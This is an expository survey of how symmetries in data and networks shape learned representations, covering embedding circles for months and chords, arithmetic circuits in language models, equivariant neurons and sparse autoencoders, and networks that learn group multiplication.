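*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result from cycles to other groups. Suppose a group acts on a family of words so that, for any two words, exactly one transformation takes the first to the second. Suppose also that the statistics are invariant, meaning that M(g·x, g·y) = M(x, y) for every transformation g and all words x and y. By their theorem, the coordinates of the embeddings are then entries of the matrices of the group's irreducible representations.

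For the main step of the proof, let P be the matrix that permutes the words according to g. Invariance then means that MP = PM, the same condition that an equivariant layer places on its weight matrix. If Mv = cv, then M(Pv) = PMv = c(Pv), so transforming a pattern gives another pattern of the same strength. The patterns of one strength therefore form a space that is closed under the group, and such a space splits into irreps. The group determines which shapes are possible, but their sizes depend on the text.

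Storan and colleagues tested the theorem on three families. They rotated all the predicted vectors together to fit the actual ones, then measured the cosine of the angle between each word's predicted and actual vectors. They repeated the test with shuffled labels.

| Family | Transformations | Source of the counts | Average cosine | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 12 shifts | 17 million words of Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.35 |
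| Major and minor chords | 12 transpositions, 12 inversions | 371 Bach chorales | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Stars and constellations | Rotations of the sky | Four astronomy books | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The results for the months match the known result. Most occurrences of "may" are the verb, so the researchers kept only those that appeared to mean the month, which raised the average cosine from 0.90 to 0.96.

The chords are a new case because their group is not a cycle. Transposition moves a chord up or down the scale, and inversion turns it upside down, which makes a major chord minor. Unlike in a cycle, the order of these operations matters. The researchers averaged each set of entries of M that should be equal under the symmetry, which reduced 300 separate numbers to 19. The averaged matrix still accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the original. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords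 accounted for nearly as much.

The largest predicted shape consists of two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. Transposing a chord by one semitone moves it 150 degrees around its circle, so chords seven semitones apart are neighbours. This ordering is the circle of fifths, which other researchers had already found in embeddings trained on about 89,000 popular songs. The cosine of 0.98 is for this largest plane, and the next two planes have cosines of 0.94 and 0.80. A small Transformer trained on chord sequences had the same pair of circles.

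If the statistics are nearly invariant under a symmetry, the shape of the word embeddings follows mathematically. The high cosines for months and chords are therefore mainly evidence that the text and music have that symmetry. Nothing guarantees that a language model will learn the same shapes, so the evidence for them in language models is purely empirical.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when asked how close they are in the sky. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them, the theory predicts that the patterns should be spherical harmonics, the waves that fit on a sphere, in blocks of three, five, seven and so on. The first block gives a star's position on the sphere, and the later blocks vary more rapidly across the sky. Storan and colleagues found these blocks in the predicted order in five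 of the seven models. A sixth was borderline, and in the seventh the pattern was weak by every measure. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the average cosine for the first block was 0.92.

The astronomy books are weaker evidence. The researchers started with 24 books and kept the four in which stars that are close in the sky also tended to occur together in the text. The Wikipedia text showed no such tendency. The result therefore applies to guides that lead a reader across the sky, not to astronomical writing in general. The four books contain only 131,000 words. In simulations that assumed exact symmetry, a corpus of that size usually gave a cosine between 0.27 and 0.56, and matching Mistral Large 2 took 32 to 64 times as much text.

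### Parallelograms from yes-or-no attributes

The best-known regularity in word embeddings is that the vectors for some sets of four words nearly form a parallelogram. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explains this by giving each word a set of hidden attributes with two possible values, such as royal or not and male or female, instead of a continuous variable such as the time of year. Words that share a value occur together more often.

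Suppose words that agree on royalty occur together four times as often as words that differ on it, and words that agree on gender do so twice as often. Write each attribute as +1 or −1, with a for one word and b for the other. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of co-occurrence relative to chance, which is close to M, is

0.69 · a₁b₁ + 0.35 · a₂b₂,

where 0.69 is half the logarithm of 4 and 0.35 is half the logarithm of 2. Vectors whose dot products equal this sum have the coordinates √0.69 · a₁ and √0.35 · a₂, which gives:

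| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| King | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Queen | 0.83 | −0.59 |
| Man | −0.83 | 0.59 |
| Woman | −0.83 | −0.59 |

King minus man plus woman is (0.83, −0.59), which is queen. The symmetry here is flipping one attribute in every word at once. For example, exchanging male and female leaves all the products a₂b₂ unchanged. This group's irreps are one-dimensional, and each flip either keeps a coordinate or multiplies it by −1, so the words fall at the corners of a box instead of on a circle.

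These parallelograms also remain when researchers remove every occurrence of the word pairs that define the relation, such as "king" with "queen", because the rest of the vocabulary carries the same attributes, as with the months. Karkada and colleagues combined both kinds of variable in one model and found that the seasonal circle and the yes-or-no attributes lie in directions at right angles to each other.

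### The same shape in different directions

In the parallelogram, a shared direction represents a real similarity. The step from king to queen is parallel to the step from man to woman because both pairs differ in the same variable, gender. Months and chords vary along different variables, season and pitch respectively, which happen to have similar symmetries.

The same theory suggests what this does to their positions. Suppose one body of text contains both months and major chords, and a month and a chord never occur together more or less often than chance predicts. All the entries of M between the two families are then zero. If the vectors reproduce M, the dot product of any month with any chord is zero too, so the two families lie in planes at right angles. Their circles might have these coordinates:

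- month m: (cos 30°m, sin 30°m, 0, 0)
- chord n: (0, 0, cos 150°n, sin 150°n)

The months and the chords form circles of the same shape, but a rule learned on the months does not transfer to the chords. A matrix that rotates the first two numbers by 30 degrees moves every month forward by one and leaves every chord where it is. Laying one circle over the other matches a step of one month with a step of five semitones. That is one of the four steps allowed when pairing months with notes, but it comes from how Bach used chords, not from any link with the calendar.

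This argument applies only to embeddings learned from pair counts. A network that processes both families through the same few units can learn similar representations for them, as Hinton's family-tree network did. Only tests on a large language model itself can show whether it does the same with its circles.

### What models do with their circles

The closest test is in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, where Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour time, such as "what month is six months after August?", and plain sums such as "6+8=". If the model computed the answers by rotating around a circle, it would need a circle with twelve positions for months and one with seven for weekdays.

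Instead, it used the same addition mechanism for everything. August is the eighth month, so the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. The researchers established this in several steps:

1. They trained a search procedure to find the directions in which the model stores the result, separately for each task. In every task, the result appeared at the end of the prompt around layer 18 of the model's 32. The circle of months did not appear there until layers 22 to 25.
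2. They copied the stored result of "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". For months, this worked about as often as the model answered correctly on its own.
3. They copied the result of a month question into a plain sum. In more than 60 percent of cases the model then gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, and it never answered with a month.
4. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 that do most of the adding. Switching them off lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 percent.

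The neurons use waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which suit decimal arithmetic but not cycles of seven or twelve.

This result is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, which changed the circular representation at the word for the day or month. The model can use the circle to represent the month in the question and do the calculation elsewhere in another form.

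The model uses a similarity between domains here. Converting a total into a month is a structure-preserving map, because adding 12 to the total never changes the month, and the model has similar maps from numbers to weekdays and hours. But the domains share counting, which people apply to all of them, rather than their circles. The model also fails to connect these tasks with their abstract form. Feucht and colleagues found that it could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, and Engels and colleagues had seen similar failures in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may work differently.

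A circle can also suggest more structure than a model has. A true ring would have meaningful points between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" moved the representation slightly towards Monday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that the arrangement of weekdays and months inside a model roughly matches that of its output probabilities.

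Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the points between weekdays on the circle. They moved Llama-3.1-8B's representation of a weekday around the circle at a constant speed, starting in an early layer. The output changed in seven steps, barely changing near each day and changing quickly between days. When they intervened in a layer close to the output instead, as the manifold-steering experiments had, the change was smoother. They suggest that activations so near the end feed almost directly into the output, so smoothness there is weak evidence of how the model represents days.

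They also looked for anything the model might store between two days:

- **Time of day.** Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the same distance in the direction that separates early from late, which is almost at right angles to the circle, changed it by one to two hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the day around the circle about as much as "early" and "late" did.
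- **Uncertainty.** Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the representation towards the centre of the circle instead of around it.
- **Ordinary text.** In thousands of excerpts from the web, the preceding words shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted this common shift, the days formed seven separate clusters.

The symmetry for weekdays therefore consists of seven shifts rather than rotations by arbitrary angles. This fits the theory of co-occurrence, which predicts the positions of the seven names but not the arcs between them. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might give a different result.

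### A test for recognised similarity

An experiment could test whether a model uses the similarity between two families of concepts or only represents them with the same shape. The families would need to have the same symmetry but rarely occur together, such as months and musical notes. Because people number months, the experiment would also have to rule out the shared addition circuit as the explanation, for example by switching off its neurons or by choosing families that people do not usually count.

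Researchers could first measure the angle between the planes of the two circles. They would then use only months to learn the change in activations that corresponds to moving one step forward, and apply that change to notes. If this moved the model's answer to the next note in the circle, months and notes would share a code for the step. Finally, they would train the model on a new rule about months and test whether it applied the rule to notes without further training. A control family with the same words in a scrambled order would show whether any gain came from the symmetry.

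Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Storan and colleagues measured months, chords and stars in separate bodies of text and separate models, so the directions of their circles and spheres cannot be compared in a common space. Feucht and colleagues copied activations between domains, but only between domains that people count. Minegishi and colleagues used sets that shared their relation symbols. A direct test would have to leave those symbols out, so that the model could rely only on the common symmetry.

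## Whether the structure gives concepts a person can read

A circle of twelve points inside a network could represent the months or the major chords. The circle shows which points are neighbours, but a person has to look at the words or chords that produce the points to learn what it represents. The same limit applies to any internal representation with a known symmetry, and Schur's lemma shows how much the symmetry does not determine.

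### Mixing copies of an irrep

Suppose a network processes overhead pictures of a harbour and stores three arrows, one each for a ship's heading, the wind direction and the current direction. Each arrow turns with the picture, so the internal representation contains three copies of the same irrep. A second network stores sums of these arrows instead.

| Arrow | Original picture | After a quarter turn anticlockwise |
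|---|---|---|
| Ship | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Wind | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Current | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Ship + wind | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Wind + current | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Ship + current | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

The sums turn exactly as the originals do, so both networks pass every test of equivariance. The second network has lost no information either. Its next layer can recover the ship's heading by adding the first and third sums, subtracting the second and halving the result.

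Any invertible 3×3 matrix of coefficients would work equally well for mixing the arrows, because rotating them before or after mixing gives the same result. By Schur's lemma, these mixtures are the only invertible linear changes that respect rotation for arrows in three-dimensional space. In the plane, a mixture can also turn each arrow by a fixed angle.

A change of basis that respects the symmetry cannot mix features from different irreps. Suppose a representation holds three 3D vectors and four numbers that rotation leaves unchanged, 13 numbers in all. An arbitrary invertible change of basis has 13² = 169 adjustable numbers, while one that respects rotation has 3² + 4² = 25. If each feature could change only in scale, there would be 7. The symmetry therefore rules out most changes of basis but still allows features from the same irrep to mix.

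Symmetry determines how a feature transforms but not what it means. This is a serious limit because many of the concepts people want to read, such as what kind of object a picture shows, do not change under rotation, so rotation symmetry does not distinguish them. A disentangled representation has the same gap, since it separates position from hue but puts everything that no transformation changes into one part.

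Something else has to select particular features, and a nonlinear function can do this because it acts on each feature separately. If a layer shortens every arrow by 1, the ship and wind arrows vanish, but their sum, which has length 1.41, does not. Mixing the arrows beforehand would therefore change the layer's result. Training can then settle on particular arrows because they suit the calculation, whether or not they match a human concept. Even complete knowledge of a network's behaviour may not be enough to identify its features. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a class of networks on finite groups whose behaviour determines their weights only up to a unitary change of basis, the complex counterpart of a rotation, at each neuron.

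### Families of neurons in vision networks

Researchers have nevertheless found readable features arranged by symmetry in networks that were not designed to be symmetric. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. Many of its neurons are transformed copies of one another. Ten of them detect curves, each at a different orientation. Rotating an image that excites one of these ten makes the others fire in turn, so rotation approximately permutes them, as it permutes the channels of a group convolution.

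Other families detect the same feature in different hues, at different sizes or in mirror image. Some families combine two kinds of change. For example, a colour-contrast neuron responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Moving both hues halfway round the colour wheel swaps them, which has the same effect as turning the detector by 180 degrees.

The weights between layers follow the same pattern. The weight from one neuron to another is roughly equal to the weight between their transformed copies, a condition that group convolutions enforce. In one circuit, the network combines detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads into one that responds to heads facing either way.

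Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which they forced half of the neurons to have 16 rotated copies. It developed counterparts of InceptionV1's curve detectors and fur-direction detectors, which supports the idea that these features are natural ones for images. Its accuracy was very poor because they made no effort to tune it, so the experiment provides no evidence that the design performs well.

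Families of neurons related by a symmetry make a network quicker to read. Once a person has understood one curve detector, they need only the angle of each of the other nine. But the label "curve" came from looking at images that excite the neuron, and the symmetry only extended that label to the rest of the family. Some families lack a member, and others vary in ways that don't form a mathematical group, such as from short-snouted to long-snouted dogs.

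### Sparse autoencoders with a symmetry

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers try to separate these features with sparse autoencoders, which they also used to find the circles of weekdays and months.

Sparsity can remove some of the ambiguity that symmetry leaves. If the harbour has a ship but no wind or current, only one of the three original arrows is nonzero, but two of the three sums are nonzero. A method that favours solutions with few active features will therefore select the original arrows.

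Symmetric data cause a new problem for this method, according to Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*. Unless a network is invariant to rotation, one galaxy photographed in four orientations produces four different sets of activations, and an ordinary dictionary may need four entries for the same feature. Their version needs one entry and has two parts:

1. The autoencoder learns to give all orientations of an image the same coefficients, and to reconstruct the activations for the image in its original orientation.
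2. A separate matrix M learns how a quarter turn of the image changes the activations. Multiplying by M once, twice or three times then gives the activations for the other orientations.

The second part works only if a single matrix, M, can describe how rotation changes the activations for every image. Erdogan and Lucic tested this on several networks by measuring how much M explained of the variance in activations for rotated images. They compared the result with a baseline that assumes rotation leaves the activations unchanged.

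| Images | Network | Assuming no change | With M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | Small convolutional network | 18% | 99% |
| Geometric shapes | Vision Transformer | 95% | 98% |
| Galaxies | Large convolutional network | 91% | 94% |
| Blood cells | Vision Transformer | 78% | 88% |

Erdogan and Lucic then built artificial activations, each with 16 numbers, using between 8 and 32 known features. As the number of features grew, the equivariant autoencoders found directions closer to the true ones than ordinary autoencoders did, and detected more reliably when each feature was active. However, the equivariant autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic suggest that an ordinary autoencoder can lower its reconstruction error by using directions that match no true feature but help to rebuild many different inputs.

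Because real images come with no list of true features, Erdogan and Lucic tested the autoencoders' features by training simple classifiers on them to sort galaxies into four types and blood cells into 18. The features from equivariant autoencoders gave the most accurate classifiers in both cases, and on galaxies these matched classifiers trained on the network's own activations. The equivariant autoencoders generally reconstructed less accurately than ordinary ones. Among the three equivariant versions tested on galaxies, the one with the best reconstructions gave the worst classifiers.

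A galaxy's type does not depend on its orientation, so these tasks favour a method that sets orientation aside. The images of shapes are a fairer test because most of the questions about them depended on position or orientation. The equivariant autoencoders did best on those images too. But all these scores measure how useful the features are to a classifier, and Erdogan and Lucic did not ask people to interpret the features.

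### Networks that learn group arithmetic

In group arithmetic, a network receives two elements of a group and must output their product. Mathematicians already know all the structure involved, so researchers can compare what they find in the weights with a complete theory.

The simplest case is addition modulo n. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart small Transformers trained on this task. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount that these Transformers placed each number on several circles, much like the circles of months in language models. On a circle of frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 360°·ka/n. The network adds the angles for a and b and gives each possible answer c a score that is the sum, over its frequencies, of

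cos(360°·k(a + b − c)/n).

Every term is 1 when c is the correct answer. If n is 12 and the network uses only k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.87, close to the correct answer's 1. If the network also uses k = 5, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.

Each circle carries an irrep of the cyclic group. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the account to other groups by replacing angles with matrices. For an irrep ρ, the network would look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiply them to get ρ(ab). It would then score each c by the trace, or diagonal sum, of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab.

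Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network to combine permutations of five or six items but found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. Instead, each neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, and permutations with the same value formed a coset. A coset is the set obtained by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. For example, the 120 permutations of five items divide into five cosets of 24 according to where they send item 5.

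One neuron can check whether the combined permutation sends item 5 to place 1:

1. The network assigns the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five places.
2. The permutation that acts first moves item 5 to some place, and the neuron receives that place's number.
3. The other permutation moves some place's contents to place 1, and the neuron receives minus that place's number.
4. The sum is zero if the two places are the same, which happens exactly when the combined permutation sends item 5 to place 1.

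ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so another neuron with the signs reversed is needed to represent them. Together, neurons for all 25 pairs of item and place determine the permutation.

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by changing the networks. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps both positive and negative sums, reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The account predicts this improvement, and they saw no reason to expect it if the networks were multiplying matrices. In 126 of 128 networks trained on five items, removing the neurons that did not follow cosets left the accuracy unchanged.

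### How the two readings fit together

The numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 add up to zero, and such zero-sum lists carry an irrep of the permutations, as they did for interchangeable symbols. The neuron in the example therefore belongs to a single irrep as well as being constant on cosets, so both descriptions are correct.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found the structure that links irreps and cosets. Each neuron uses a finite set of vectors in the space of the irrep, and the group only permutes these vectors. For permutations of four items, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Their dot products with the vector (1, ½, 0) are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A neuron that follows one corner receives one of these four values, depending on where the permutation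 sends that corner. The six permutations that send it to the same place form a coset and give the same value. Wu and colleagues prove that a function on the group has this form exactly when it belongs to a single irrep and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

The link also explains an earlier result. The permutations of five items have two closely related irreps of dimension 4, but networks learn one much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the common irrep and 10 for the rare one. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each pair of vectors, so it takes 25 neurons for the common irrep and 100 for the rare one.

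Wu and colleagues tested the proposed explanations by turning each into a proof of the network's accuracy. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised network, then calculates how far the real network can depart from it without giving wrong answers. A good explanation should guarantee high accuracy in less time than running every input. For 100 networks trained on permutations of five items, the explanation based on cosets alone gave no guarantee. The combined explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. It gave no guarantee for about half of the 100 networks, many of which did not fit the explanation. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the same explanation can be turned into a proof in more than one way.

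They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not hold, and the effects were in the same direction. An intervention can therefore seem to support a wrong interpretation.

Modular addition produced a similar dispute. Other researchers had found that some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, so they seemed to use a different algorithm. McCracken and colleagues describe both kinds of network with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that a neuron treats similarly but not identically. Exact cosets do not help when n is prime, because the cycle then contains no smaller cycles. Suppose n is 7 and a neuron follows a wave of frequency 2. The wave is positive at 3, 0 and 4, which are neighbours if we go round the cycle in steps of 4 (0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 and back to 0). By this account, each network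 combines several such neighbourhoods until only one answer fits them all.

Theory now partly explains why irreps appear. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) shows that in networks that square their activations, the solution that best separates right from wrong answers is made of irreps. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when such a network is trained from small random weights, each neuron ends up with a single irrep and its complex conjugate. Each surviving coefficient is a product of two vectors, as in the circuits that Wu and colleagues found.

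Theory is less complete about which irreps appear. In He and colleagues' experiments, higher-dimensional irreps appeared more often, because random initialization gives them a larger share of the weights. *Math for AI safety* lists the exact probability of each irrep appearing as an open problem.

These tasks are unusually favourable to interpretation because the networks are small, researchers can test every possible input, and the theory of irreps is complete. Yet two groups of specialists inferred different algorithms from the same kind of weights, and the interpretation that reconciles them accounts for only about half of the networks.

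### When symmetric data mislead a comparison

Researchers often compare networks with each other, or with brains, by how similarly each represents pairs of stimuli. They measure this similarity as the dot product of the activations for the two stimuli in each pair. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that two networks can differ on this measure even when they perform the same task equally well.

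Their simplest example has four neurons that respond to directions around a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The first neuron's preferred direction is arbitrary. The table compares a network whose preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees with one whose preferred directions are 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees.

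| Stimulus | Neurons at 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Neurons at 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| Dot product | 0 | 0.5 |

A linear calculation recovers the stimulus perfectly from either code. But in the similarity analysis, the two directions are unrelated in one network and partly alike in the other. Someone reading individual neurons would also see a difference, because for these stimuli the first network has one neuron per direction and the second seems to mix them.

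The discrepancy arises because shifting the preferred directions does not simply rotate the activation vectors. In networks whose symmetry acts on activations by rotation matrices, as in many equivariant designs, the dot products stay the same. Using more neurons also reduces the discrepancy. With eight evenly spaced neurons of the same kind, the dot products vary by about 0.1 instead of 0.5, after rescaling so that each stimulus has similarity 1 with itself. But training can undo this benefit. In some experiments, 15 neurons ended up pointing in only four directions.

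Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct rotated images of one handwritten Japanese character. The measured similarity of two networks fell steeply as their preferred directions moved apart (correlation −0.91), but reconstruction error hardly depended on those directions. This result applies only to tasks that respect the symmetry. For example, if upright characters mattered more than tilted ones, the position of the neurons would matter too.

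### Fractured and entangled representations

The representations themselves may be badly organised, apart from any problems with the methods for reading them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that ordinary training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another.

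Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. A small network draws each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. Evolution changed the weights and added neurons and connections, so the networks started simple and grew. Because the input is a position, each neuron's activations over all positions also form a picture, so a person can see what the neuron contributes.

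Kumar and colleagues took an evolved network that produces a picture, such as a skull, and used gradient descent to train another network to produce the same picture. The outputs were nearly identical, but the evolved network's neurons showed simple patterns that followed the picture's symmetry, while the trained network's were irregular. Changing single weights also varied the picture in more meaningful ways in the evolved network than in the trained one.

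Each of these networks draws one picture, so they are very different from language models. Kumar and colleagues treat them as an analogy and do not claim that evolution is the better method or that gradient descent must always fracture concepts. *Transformers learned factored representations* (2026) reports a contrary case, in which Transformers trained on sequences from several independent hidden processes learned to track each process separately. In one test, this would take 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242.

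Gradient descent can also find more regular patterns in the picture networks themselves. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom helped propose the fractured-representation hypothesis, add a second network that tries to compress the first one's activations. The first network is trained both to do its task and to be easy to compress. On Picbreeder's butterfly, its neurons' patterns followed the symmetry of the wings much more closely with the compressor than they did without it.

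Sheppard and colleagues also trained a Transformer on division modulo 97. Networks trained on such problems often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the compressor, the Transformer solved at least 99 percent of new problems after about a twelfth as many training steps as with weight decay alone. The researchers judged the butterfly by eye, and the arithmetic test measures how soon the network generalises, not how easily a person can read it.

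### Neurons that may already be readable

In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that ordinary networks need much less untangling than researchers thought. Cammarata, who co-authored the work on InceptionV1, had long accepted superposition as the reason almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret. After standard improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general instead of several for different kinds of car, and did not pack unrelated things into one neuron.

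Cammarata reports similar results for language models. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B treated the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate cases. About 90 percent of the cases had one main function, another 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Many responses that seemed unrelated had developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

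Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how weak an activation the audit counts and on what counts as one job. If they hold up, a network does not need built-in symmetry to have readable neurons. Yang and colleagues' symbol abstraction heads are also readable parts that nobody designed, though they are attention heads rather than neurons.

Sheppard and colleagues mention the essay and reply that describing a representation is different from judging whether it is good. The two positions are compatible, because every neuron could be readable while the network as a whole was fractured. A picture network might have one neuron for the butterfly's left wing and another for its right wing, each easy to name, with nothing connecting the two.

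A person can read all ten of InceptionV1's curve detectors, and their weights are nearly rotated copies of one another. But the network had to learn each detector's weights separately, and a later change to one need not carry over to the other nine. In a group convolution, all the rotated copies share one filter, so a change to it applies to every orientation. Building in the symmetry would unify the curve detectors, but a person would still have to look at images to discover that they detect curves.
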